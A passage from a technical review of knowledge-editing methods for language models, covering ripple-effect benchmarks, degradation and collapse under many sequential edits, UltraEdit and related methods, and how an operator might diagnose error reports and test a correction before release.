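*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named such consequences "ripple effects" and introduced a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. The methods it tested often failed to make consistent changes, and a simple in-context editing method did best.

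*SUIT* (2025), which introduces a newer locate-then-edit method, reports RippleEdits scores for 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The table gives the scores as percentages, with examples adapted to the Chancellor.

| Type of question | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Which office does Friedrich Merz hold? | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| A further step from the new answer | Who is the Chancellor's spouse? | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
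| A step that leads to the edited subject | Who heads the government of the country Munich is in? | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Another name for the subject | Who is the Bundeskanzler? | 13.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Other answers that remain valid | Who else has been Chancellor? | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Other facts about the subject | Where does the Chancellor work? | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

All three methods failed completely on questions that reach the subject through another fact. The question about Munich never mentions Germany or the Chancellor, so it lacks the text that would produce the edited key. The model has to work out "Germany" internally, and may do so only after the layer that holds the edit. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) found signs of this in GPT-2 Large, where multi-step questions used components in the middle and late layers that are inactive during single-step recall.

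Reversed questions are nearly as hard. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compiles published results for GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, in which editing a fact in one direction raised scores on the reversed question by at most 2.9 points. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the most challenging kind of ripple effect and uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts. The operator can do something similar by hand, with a separate edit request for each consequence, but this adds work, and each extra weight edit risks damaging the model.

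Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built UniEdit, the largest of these benchmarks, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It has about 311,000 entries in 25 subject areas. Many questions combine several difficulties, such as a chain of facts, a reversed relation and an unfamiliar name for the subject. Its generalization score covers these consequences of an edit as well as rewordings. The table gives results for single edits to Llama 3.1 8B.

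| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

The unedited model scored 51.8 on generalization. ROME and GRACE did not improve on that score, and AlphaEdit raised it by about three points. SERAC and IKE scored much higher, but they also changed more answers that should have stayed the same. Both methods make the correction available to the model as text while it produces an answer.

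### Consequences that nobody can specify

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that the right set of changes is often undefined. Philosophers have long studied belief revision, or how a rational person should adjust other beliefs after learning something new, without reaching a generally accepted answer. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the report doesn't show which.

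An edit request that states only that Scholz has left office doesn't identify his successor, and even one that names Merz doesn't identify the new finance minister. A new Chancellor usually brings in new ministers, so the model should become less sure who holds that post. How much less sure depends on its other beliefs. Hase and colleagues point out that two rational reasoners with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Edit requests in the standard datasets also lack the source and context that people use to decide how much to trust a new claim.

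Hase and colleagues trained a small transformer with 83 million weights on an artificial world of 100,000 facts, so that the right answers would be known. Some facts made others more likely. For instance, where a person had studied affected that person's probable occupation. The researchers edited the transformer by training a LoRA adapter on the new fact. A Bayesian model used the same evidence to calculate the correct probabilities after each edit.

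The transformer gave the edited fact correctly every time. When the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a linked question, it got only 1% of the linked answers right. Answers about other people hardly changed. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that such a small model lacks some basic logical abilities, and a larger one might do better. But even a much better model could not supply a finance minister's name that can't be inferred from the request.

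Ye and colleagues make a related mathematical argument that many different models could give the new answer to the edited question and still differ on what follows from that answer. Training on the new answer alone therefore can't select the right model. The resulting model depends on the original model, the editing method and even technical settings such as the optimiser's.

An operator's edit request should therefore list the consequences that have definite answers, such as the Chancellor's party. For other consequences, it is safer to let the model search or answer "I don't know."

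### Reasoning models

Some recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could make it much easier for them to work out the consequences of an edit. Asked for the Chancellor's party, such a model can first write that the Chancellor is Friedrich Merz and then recall his party as a separate, simple question. Ye and colleagues applied older editing methods to recent models and questioned them as a user would question a chatbot. A high proportion of the edits carried over to complex questions, and more capable models did better. Standard multi-step tests use teacher forcing and make the model complete a sentence directly, without reasoning first. These tests can therefore overrate an edit's reliability and underrate how well the model applies it to related questions.

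*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for Vision-R1, a model that reasons about images and text. Vision-R1 was trained to write its reasoning in one marked block and its answer in another. After single edits with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, none of its outputs had this format, and with GRACE only 0.5% did. With IKE, which doesn't change the weights, 85.5% did. The methods had near-perfect scores under teacher forcing because the model never reasoned in that test. For WISE, the gap between that score and success in free generation reached 99 points.

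Huang and colleagues also found that the model could reject a correction while reasoning. In one example, they gave it a photograph of the UNAM Central Library in Mexico along with an edit that called the building Brasenose College, Oxford. The model identified the library and rejected the edit. The researchers count this as a failure, but an operator would usually want a model to reject a false claim that contradicts the picture. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning doesn't refer to the edited fact. The loss of format is more serious, since it could occur after a true correction just as easily.

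The two studies used different models and inputs, so they don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that an operator should test each reasoning model separately and read its reasoning as well as its answers. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* also included reasoning models in its tests and found that a simple retrieval system did better than every weight-editing method in every condition.

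### Long answers

A long answer gives the model more chances to contradict a correction. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) explains that the model has to stay consistent with the new fact throughout a whole text, such as a biography, not just in the next few words.

Common scores for long texts can miss a contradiction. *AnyEdit++* uses BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text, and BERTScore, which compares the two texts by similarity of meaning. A 200-word answer that matches the reference except for once naming Scholz as the current Chancellor would still score highly on both.

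*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) checks consistency more directly. It edits the opinions that a model attributes to public figures, then checks whether the evidence in the model's answers supports the new opinions. An answer with supporting evidence earns two points. An answer that states the new opinion and then contradicts it earns one point, as does an answer with no evidence, so the average score can't show how often models contradict themselves.

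### What newer methods have improved

Newer methods have narrowed the gap between how often a model repeats a correction under test conditions and how often it does so in free text. Jung and colleagues' method, GLIME, trains the model on each new fact along with some earlier edits and pairs of better and worse replies to unrelated prompts. It also keeps each update away from directions that earlier edits used. In tests where Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own answers, GLIME scored 83% on reliability and 80% on generalization, compared with 60% and 51% for AlphaEdit.

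The training on unrelated replies made the model much better at using the new facts. Without it, reliability hardly changed, at 82.6%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. A model can therefore repeat a new fact but be unable to use it when the question takes another form.

It remains difficult to make an edit carry through to a fact's consequences without disturbing nearby facts. GLIME answered 18% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with AlphaEdit's 8%, but its locality, which measures how well nearby facts are preserved, was only 38%. After editing the weights to correct the Chancellor's name, the operator would still need to ask the model about the Chancellor's party, spouse and predecessor, and correct any wrong answers.

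## What happens as corrections accumulate

An operator who corrects a model every day soon makes hundreds of edits to the same few matrices. Published results on long sequences of edits seem to conflict. In the free-answer test by Yang and colleagues, average success fell to 9.3% after 1,000 edits, while the makers of UltraEdit, a newer method, report scores above 80% after two million.

### How repeated edits damage a model

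ROME's formula gives every other key a share of each correction. If $r_i$ is the error that edit $i$ corrects and $s_i(q)$ is the share that reaches an unrelated key $q$, then $n$ edits move the layer's output for $q$ by about

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,s_i(q)$$

Overlap between corrections can matter more than their number. Suppose each correction has length 1 and $q$ receives 1% of it. If 1,000 corrections point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel out and move the output by about 0.3. If they all point the same way, they move it by 10.

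The changes made by different edits are likely to overlap somewhat. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the gradient for an edit into a part that all edits share and a part specific to the fact. The shared part pushes the model in the same direction each time, so its effects add up.

The statistics that should limit this damage also go out of date. ROME and MEMIT compute $C$, their record of the directions that ordinary text uses, from the original model. MEMIT edits several layers, and a change in layer 3 alters the keys that reach layer 8, so the formula for layer 8 protects the directions that ordinary text used before the edits. AlphaEdit also stores the keys of earlier edits, but it computed them with earlier versions of the weights.

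The changes can also get larger. Ma and colleagues measured each AlphaEdit update during 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and found that the updates grew steadily. A matrix with larger values tends to produce larger outputs. In most current transformers, each layer's output is added to a running total, which the next layer rescales before using it, so one oversized output can leave the others with little effect. Later layers then receive vectors unlike any they received in training. The next edit starts from this damaged model and may need an even larger change.

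### Forgetting and collapse

Ma and colleagues distinguish forgetting, in which new edits interfere with old ones, from collapse, in which the whole model drifts from its original state.

A model edited with ROME can lose a correction after a single later edit, because ROME's key doesn't depend on the relation. If the operator corrects the Chancellor's name and later the Chancellor's salary, the second edit maps nearly the same key to a new value, and the model may stop answering "Merz". The loss can also be gradual. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one fact at a time, it lost many of the earliest ones.

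After a collapse, the model also fails on questions that no edit was meant to change. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, made 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT. The score fell from 36.8% before editing to 0.1% on the edited questions, and from 38.9% to 1.4% on unrelated questions. An operator can reapply old corrections if only those are failing, but has to restore the model's earlier weights after a collapse.

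### Half a million changes from Wikidata

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested editing on a realistic volume of changes. Its benchmark, WikiBigEdit, compares successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024. A program collected new or changed facts, removed ambiguous ones and used a language model to turn the rest into questions. This produced 506,035 questions in eight batches of about 27,000 to 122,000.

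Many of these changes involve long-standing facts rather than recent events. The questions include who supervised the doctorate of Omar Khayyám, the medieval Persian scholar, and which continent the Russian city of Krasnodar is in. WikiBigEdit therefore tests how well a model handles a large volume of facts, many of them obscure, more than how well it keeps up with a changing world.

Each edited question has a reworded version and another in the style of a character, such as a pirate or a detective. A locality question covers a similar subject and relation but has a different answer. Some questions combine two changed facts. For example, Wikidata records that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, so a two-step question can be "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" Only about 3.9% of the changes could be combined this way.

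The experiments used five models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and xGen. On Llama 2, the scores for ROME, MEMIT and R-ROME (a revised version of ROME) all fell to nearly zero within about 250 edits. WISE kept up with retrieval for almost 500 edits, then sank back to the model's starting score within 10,000, losing its corrections without destroying the model. The same happened on Llama 3 and Mistral.

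MEMIT's original paper reported success with 10,000 edits, so Thede and colleagues varied the number of edits that MEMIT made at once. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, the first batch worked but later ones made the model collapse. Making all 10,000 edits in a single batch caused no collapse, but accuracy on the edited questions was lower than before editing. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reported a better result with 10,000 edits in one batch on Llama 3, so the outcome also seems to depend on the model or the facts being edited.

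Thede and colleagues compared these editors with retrieval and fine-tuning. Their retrieval system stores every edited question with its answer and adds the two closest matches to the prompt. For fine-tuning, they trained a rank-4 LoRA adapter on each batch, going over the facts ten times. A second version, LoRA with merging, averages the weights after each batch, with 75% from the base model and 25% from the newly trained one. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models and all eight batches.

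| Method | Edited question | Reworded | In character | Two-step | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| Retrieval | 97.1 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| LoRA | 52.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 55.7 |

These scores probably overstate how often a user would get the right answer. The unedited models scored 45.4%, even though the benchmark lists 82% of the questions as unsolved, so the score seems to give partial credit for matching tokens, as teacher-forced tests do. The locality column gives accuracy on the neighbouring questions, so it can rise when an update improves those answers.

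Retrieval did best on almost every measure, and even with the full store it took at most twice as long to answer. It scored 97.1% on edited questions, as expected, because the store contains those exact questions. On reworded questions, accuracy for older batches declined as the store filled with newer entries. A growing store can therefore make old corrections harder to find, even though the model's weights never change.

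Retrieval did much worse on the two-step questions. The question about podcasts doesn't mention the iPod, so a search based on its wording can easily miss the entry about the manufacturer. The system found the first fact less than half the time, the second even less often, and both only 10% of the time. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models did little better than with one. They hadn't been trained to combine retrieved facts, and they could search only once. A current model that reasons step by step and searches again after finding "iPod" would probably do better.

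Plain LoRA worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, then its score fell back to where it started or lower. Mistral, which dropped to 29.2% on edited questions, also lowered plain LoRA's average score. LoRA with merging learned more slowly but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates, and later training improved some answers from earlier batches. When the new weights made up half of the merged average instead of a quarter, performance started higher but declined faster.

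Thede and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning matches or beats specialised editors at this scale. The comparison gave fine-tuning an advantage, though, because LoRA was trained on tens of thousands of facts together, while the editors received theirs in sequence. The result is relevant to an operator who can wait weeks to gather a large batch of corrections, but less so to one who urgently needs to correct a single fact, such as the Chancellor's name.

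### UltraEdit and its two million edits

UltraEdit starts from the same two vectors as MEND, the hidden state $h$ that enters the chosen matrix and the gradient $g$ at its output, but applies a fixed formula to them instead of a trained network. It needs neither the table of Wikipedia keys nor the slow search for a new value.

UltraEdit joins the two vectors into one, $z = [h, g]$, and keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for every entry of $z$, updating them with each batch of edits. It then normalises the vector:

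$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Splitting $\hat z$ again gives $\tilde h$ and $\tilde g$, and the change that UltraEdit wants in the layer's output for edit $i$ is

$$v_i = -\eta\,\|\tilde h_i\|^2\,\tilde g_i$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. With the original hidden states as the rows of $H$ and the wanted changes as the rows of $V$, one matrix serves the whole batch:

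$$\Delta = (H^\top H + I)^{-1}H^\top V$$

This is the same kind of least-squares compromise that MALMEN uses. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large updates.

Ma and colleagues timed the method at 0.07 seconds per edit on Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.22 seconds for RLEdit and 6.02 seconds for AlphaEdit, so two million edits would take about 39 hours on one graphics processor. Gu and colleagues also used it to edit a model with 7 billion weights on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

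The researchers tested UltraEdit on several existing datasets and on UltraEditBench, a new set of 2,008,326 edits that they built from Wikidata. Most of the answers in UltraEditBench are very short. UltraEdit made 100 edits at a time, and they scored all the edited questions only after the last batch. The table gives percentages for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B.

| Data | Edits | Edited question | Reworded | Unrelated |
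|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | None | 36.8 | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| ZsRE | 20,000 | 90.1 | 87.4 | 49.5 |
| ZsRE | 100,000 | 87.8 | 85.5 | 46.7 |
| WikiBigEdit | None | 24.9 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| WikiBigEdit | 17,000 | 79.6 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | 500,000 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 52.3 |
| UltraEditBench | None | 27.3 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| UltraEditBench | 20,000 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 68.7 |
| UltraEditBench | 2,000,000 | 83.5 | 79.1 | 78.1 |

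GPT-J, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B scored between 80.7% and 81.7% on the edited questions after two million edits. None of the four models collapsed by this measure. But Llama 3's score on WikiBigEdit was about ten points lower after 500,000 edits than after 17,000, which looks like gradual forgetting.

The last column of the table is odd because the score on unrelated questions rose from 27.2% to 78.1% after two million edits. The score would have stayed about the same if the edits had left those answers alone, so the edits changed a large share of them, mostly towards the expected ones. Some of the unrelated questions may have been about facts covered by other edits. The model may also have learned the style of short answer that scores well on the test.

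On FEVER, a set of claims to label as true or false, unedited Llama 3 scored 0.02%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was probably not answering in the expected form. After 20,000 edits with UltraEdit it scored 95.4%, and much of that gain must have come from learning the form of the answer.

All these scores count matching tokens, as teacher-forced tests do. Gu and colleagues also had models write full answers to ZsRE questions and had a second model judge them, following the stricter test from *The Mirage of Model Editing*. The percentages below are for the edited questions.

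| Model | UltraEdit, matching tokens | UltraEdit, judged | AlphaEdit, judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1 | 52.9 | 58.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.3 | 24.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.0 | 32.7 | 0.1 |

UltraEdit was much more dependable across models, but AlphaEdit did better on Llama 3 when a judge graded the answers. That advantage came with worse performance on unrelated questions, where AlphaEdit scored 24.6% and UltraEdit 40.1%. Because judging is expensive, Gu and colleagues did it only for ZsRE, so they have no judged results for two million edits.

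Longer corrections were less stable on Mistral. UltraEdit scored 92.9% after 500 edits with long passages of text, but 62.8% after 1,000. On Llama 3, its score stayed at 93% to 94%.

### Why running averages might help

RLEdit uses the same normalisation as UltraEdit, and Ma and colleagues set out to explain why both keep working over so many edits. Subtracting the running mean removes most of the change that all edits share, which is the part that would otherwise accumulate. In the example of 1,000 corrections at the start of this section, this reduces the shift in an unrelated output from 10 to 0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the size of the updates steady even if the gradients grow or shrink as the model changes.

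Ma and colleagues treat the gradients as samples from a distribution that drifts slowly as the model changes. Each batch of edits improves the estimate of that distribution. Better estimates keep the updates limited in size and make updates for unrelated facts almost perpendicular. Small updates also keep the drift slow. The proof assumes that the drift shrinks quickly enough over time, which can't be observed directly, so Ma and colleagues checked the running estimates instead and found that they stabilized.

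Their measurements support much of this account. On GPT-J, consecutive updates were nearly perpendicular with normalisation and far from perpendicular without it. Early edits also helped later ones, which worked better when the researchers applied the full sequence than when they applied only its second half.

Both papers also cite a drop in scores without normalisation as evidence that normalisation prevents collapse, but their figures don't support this. Gu and colleagues report that average success on ZsRE across three models fell from 84.5% to 36.2% when they removed it, but the same models averaged 36.1% before any editing. Ma and colleagues' own editor scored 39.13% on Mistral without normalisation, and the unedited model scored 39.14%. In both cases the edits did almost nothing, probably because the step size was far too small without normalisation. A fair comparison would have used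 a larger one.

In another, more convincing test, Gu and colleagues kept the normalisation but stopped updating the averages during editing, and success fell to 1.1%. This supports the view that out-of-date statistics can ruin a model.

Ma and colleagues' editor, StableEdit, changes UltraEdit in two ways. It makes some extra edits before the real corrections begin so that the averages are reliable by then, and it accounts for how the entries of the gradient vary together. After 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits, StableEdit scored 72.4% on Llama 3 and 69.2% on Qwen2.5, while UltraEdit scored 69.0% and 62.7%. These scores also count matching tokens. UltraEdit's score on Qwen2.5 had dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits, so even a method that has been stable for hundreds of thousands of edits can start to fail. StableEdit takes 0.10 seconds per edit.

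The preliminary edits don't need to resemble the later ones. On Mistral, preliminary edits using medical facts worked about as well as those using facts from the test datasets. This would make choosing them easier for an operator who can't predict what users will complain about.

### Keeping earlier edits in the calculation

*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) applies recursive least squares, a standard method for updating a fit as new data arrive. In its basic form, the method looks for the matrix that best fits all the edits so far while staying close to the original weights $W_0$:

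$$\min_W\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|Wk_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\|W - W_0\|^2$$

It doesn't have to go back over every earlier edit. It starts with $A_0 = \lambda I$, and for each new key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ it computes

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + k_tk_t^\top,\qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + (v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top A_t^{-1}$$

The matrix $A_t$ records which directions earlier edits used, and each new update puts less of its change in those directions. The ten-thousandth edit takes no more computation than the first. If the keys and values stay fixed, the final matrix is the same as if the operator had fitted all the edits together.

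In a real model the keys don't stay fixed, because edits to lower layers change them. AlphaEdit uses the same recursion with $\lambda = 1$, apart from a null-space projection that does little on Llama 3 8B, and it still deteriorated after a few thousand edits. A recursive method therefore needs to account for changes in the model as well as retain the old keys.

LOKI computes the space for each update from the model's weights, so it has no table of keys to go out of date, and an operator could repeat the calculation before every edit. CaPEdit, like RLEdit, trains its editor on whole sequences of edits, so the editor learns from weights that earlier edits have changed.

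HoReN freezes the original weights, so its corrections can't accumulate in them. Its scores held up through 50,000 edits, but it is limited by wrong matches between questions and stored corrections.

### Collapse at 1,000 edits and stability at two million

The choice of method explains much of the conflict. In Gu and colleagues' test with 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, MEMIT scored 0.1% and UltraEdit 90.1%. The questions, model and scoring were the same for both methods, so UltraEdit is more stable.

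Batch size also matters because it determines how many times the weights change. In batches of 100, two million edits change the weights 20,000 times, while 20,000 edits change them only 200 times. This may be why AlphaEdit still scored 74.3% on ZsRE after 20,000 edits in Gu and colleagues' test, although it failed much earlier in other studies. But batching doesn't guarantee stability, since AlphaEdit scored only 4.5% after the same number of edits from UltraEditBench. Batching also can't explain UltraEdit's result, because UltraEdit still worked after 20,000 separate changes to the weights.

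The rest of the conflict comes from how the tests were scored. The 9.3% after 1,000 edits is the share of complete answers that a judge accepted, while the figures above 80% after two million edits are the share of tokens that matched the expected answer. On ZsRE questions with Llama 3, UltraEdit's score fell from 90.1% to 52.9% when a judge read the full answers. Its score after two million edits would probably also be lower with a judge, but nobody has published that test.

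Tests of general abilities also cover far fewer than two million edits. Gu and colleagues found almost no change on four benchmarks after 20,000 edits, and Ma and colleagues found little change on five after 30,000. In most of these tasks, the model classifies a sentence or compares two. They would not show whether the model had become worse at writing a long answer or following complicated instructions.

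An operator with a few hundred corrections should therefore not apply ROME or MEMIT one edit after another. UltraEdit is much less likely to destroy the model, but many of its corrections may still fail when users ask about them. An operator who keeps the original weights and a list of all the corrections can also apply the whole list to those weights as one batch, so that no edit builds on a damaged model.

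## Choosing and testing a correction before release

Each weight edit can disturb other answers, and each new entry in a side memory adds a chance of a wrong match. An operator should therefore check every error report before anyone edits the model, and test the result before users see it.

### From an error report to a diagnosis

Many error reports come from users who notice a wrong answer. Monitoring programs can find other errors by asking the model the same questions every day and comparing its answers with a trusted source. Changes in a database can also reveal an error before any user encounters it. Thede and colleagues had to process hundreds of gigabytes of data to build WikiBigEdit this way. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL in July 2026) used smaller official sources. Its dataset, CRAFT, takes monthly figures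 from China's National Bureau of Statistics and the annual accounts of 390 listed companies, and a script can fetch new figures as they come out.

Users can be mistaken or malicious, and databases contain errors, so the operator has to establish the right answer. To correct an answer about who is Germany's Chancellor, for example, the operator would check the German government's website and note the date Merz took office, 6 May 2025. If good sources disagree, the model should describe the disagreement, and an edit that forces it to pick one side would make its answer worse.

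The operator then tries to reproduce the error with search switched off and no stored replies. If the model now answers "Merz", the fault lies in a retrieved document or an old reply, and changing the weights would achieve nothing. If the error remains, the remedy depends on its type:

- **Missing fact.** The event came after training, and the model gives no answer or invents one. An edit can add the fact.
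- **Outdated fact.** The model gives an answer that used to be right. An edit can replace it, but the request needs dates, because the old answer is still right for questions about the past.
- **Reasoning slip.** The model gives Merz's starting date correctly but, in December 2026, says that he has been in office for three years. Both dates are right and the subtraction is wrong. An edit could fix that one sentence, which would be out of date again within months. The model needs a calculator or more training in such problems.
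- **Bad habit.** The model invents sources or agrees with whatever the user believes. This happens across many subjects, so there is no single question to edit. A line in the system prompt or further training on better replies is more likely to help.

Questioning the unedited model also shows whether it needs the correction. Tang and colleagues put the ZsRE questions to five models, which already answered 22% to 52% of them correctly. Some of the successful edits reported on ZsRE may therefore have been unnecessary. On CRAFT, none of the five models answered more than 1.8% correctly.

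### Writing down the scope

An edit request about the Chancellor should contain the question, the new answer, its source and the date from which it holds. It should also list rewordings of the question that must get the new answer, other questions whose definite answers follow from it, and similar questions whose answers must stay the same. These lists become the release test, so the operator should write them before making the edit, when nobody can yet pick questions the edited model happens to get right.

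Reports usually arrive as free text, which the operator has to turn into triples for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. *EvoEdit* measured how well these methods work when a standard program extracts the triples from whole passages. Its benchmark, MRLF-Bench, has 16,835 passages averaging 142 words, which GPT-4o-mini wrote from Wikidata entries and then altered to make them false. Each passage has two questions at each of four levels. At the first level, the model fills a gap in the passage, and at the second, it answers a reworded question. The third level adds a condition such as a date, and the fourth requires the model to combine details, such as working out how long someone held a job.

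Answers were scored with BLEU, which measures word overlap, so partly right answers get some credit. Unedited Llama 3 scored 36.2. After 100 edits, MEMIT had raised this only to 36.4 and AlphaEdit to 39.5, while plain fine-tuning on the passages reached 59.9. The model had not yet collapsed at that point, so the editors' gains were probably small because the triples left out much of what the questions were about. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit had fallen to 19.1, while fine-tuning still scored 60.4.

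EvoEdit's own method scored 64.9. It fine-tunes the model while adding random noise to the word vectors, so that the model depends less on exact wording. It then averages the most important matrices with their versions from the original model and from the previous edit. Its score still fell from 86.5 on filling gaps to 56.4 on combining details, so a model's ability to complete a passage is weak evidence that it can use the contents.

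Tang and colleagues store corrections as text instead. Their method, KEDAS, has a language model write each correction in three forms: a question with its answer, a plain statement, and a statement using another name, such as "MSFT" for Microsoft. For each user question, a search finds the closest stored corrections, and a small trained classifier discards any that are irrelevant. If any remain, the model answers using a LoRA adapter trained to make it follow supplied corrections. Otherwise, the original model answers without the adapter.

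The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAFT's official statistics, with the edits made in sequence. LTE is an earlier method that trains the whole model to follow retrieved corrections. "Near neighbours" are what the paper calls temporal locality, apparently the same statistic for another period.

| Method | Edited question | Other names | Two edits combined | Near neighbours | General questions |
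|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.6 | 21.6 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 12.2 |
| WISE | 47.5 | 47.3 | 41.3 | 29.7 | 81.0 |
| IKE | 99.8 | 55.7 | 43.0 | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| LTE | 97.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| KEDAS | 99.8 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Combining two edits might mean calculating a company's debt ratio from its total assets, supplied by one edit, and its total liabilities, supplied by another. KEDAS did better at this when it stored each correction in three forms, and scored only 71.0% with one. The classifier accounts for the perfect locality, and without it the score on near neighbours fell to 5.4%. But Tang and colleagues trained the classifier on other CRAFT questions, which makes the test easier than real use. KEDAS preserved only 62.5% of near neighbours on the company accounts, and its locality on recent Wikidata changes was 73.9%.

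### Comparing a request with earlier ones

A new request can contradict a correction the operator has already made. If both name the same subject and relation, a program can find the conflict with a lookup. Adding dates often resolves it. For example, edits naming Scholz and Merz as chancellor of Germany are both true if the first is dated until May 2025 and the second from then on.

Conflicts are harder to find in free text. The statement "the SPD leads the German government" conflicts with the correction about Merz, but only someone who knows his party would notice. Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Commit* that ordinary vector search is weak at finding such conflicts because finding them takes several steps of reasoning. Their tool works on the lists of rules and notes that people write for AI assistants. It builds a graph of the facts in the list, uses it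 to find entries that may clash with a new one, and suggests changes for a person to accept or reject. The editing system OneEdit also uses a knowledge graph to handle conflicts.

Vaithilingam and colleagues watched 12 people use the tool. Half of them first marked all the conflicts and then dealt with each one separately, although they could have had the whole list rewritten at once. The same order makes sense for corrections, because the operator sees which earlier answers could be affected before any program changes them.

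Other researchers study conflicts inside the weights. *MuEdit* (2026) introduces a Conflict Index for edits from different tasks and orders them to reduce interference. *FABLE* (2026) gave Llama 3 8B two different descriptions of the same subject in 100 test cases, and its scores fell only slightly. Neither approach can establish which description is true, so a model that has learned both may still give users the wrong one.

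### REPAIR's loop

When a candidate fails its test, the operator can change the request or the settings and try again. REPAIR automates part of this by replacing the worst of its edited copies with one trained on the failed corrections. It does this when a copy's failure rate passes a set limit or when too many failures have built up.

After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, Wang and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.68, a generalization of 0.65 and a locality of 0.89 for REPAIR, compared with 0.45, 0.44 and 0.51 for WISE. REPAIR is slower because its repairs take time. In long runs it made 0.8 to 0.9 edits a minute, while WISE made about 1.8. The paper proves that the loop brings failures below the limit after a finite number of rounds, but the proof assumes that every round lowers the failure rate by at least a fixed amount, which an operator can't count on when two corrections conflict.

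The loop trains on the questions that exposed the failures, so good results on those questions afterwards are weak evidence that the correction works. The release test needs questions that the loop has never used, including some that cover more than the edited facts. After only 100 edits with REPAIR, accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 65.9% to 63.3%. Few operators would accept that loss in exchange for 100 corrections, though Wang and colleagues call it a slight change.

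### The release test

| What to test | Example | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Edited question | Who is the Chancellor of Germany? | Friedrich Merz |
| Paraphrases | Who heads the German government? | Friedrich Merz |
| Consequences | Which party does the Chancellor belong to? | The CDU |
| Near neighbours | Who was Chancellor in 2023? Who is Chancellor of Austria? | The same answers as before |
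| Earlier edits | Questions from past requests | The corrected answers |
| General ability | Mathematics, reading, following instructions | No meaningful fall |
| Safety behaviour | Dangerous requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | Refusals and help as before |

The model should be tested by having it write full answers under the service's own system prompt, because success under teacher forcing is weak evidence of success in ordinary use. Jung and colleagues add multiple-choice questions that offer the old answer, the new answer, an unrelated one and "uncertain". When an edit fails, the model's choice shows whether it kept the old fact or became confused. Their five tests of general ability include mathematics and following instructions, but none covers refusals, so an operator would have to add a test for them.

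A few dozen questions are enough to show that an edit about the Chancellor has failed, but rare damage elsewhere is much harder to rule out. If the model handles 300 dangerous requests correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose the old version answers 80% of general questions correctly and the edited one 79%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version answers its own random sample, the number of prompts per version is

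$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20+0.79\times0.21)}{0.01^2}\approx 25{,}550$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The other bracket is the random variation in the two samples, most of which comes from some prompts being harder than others.

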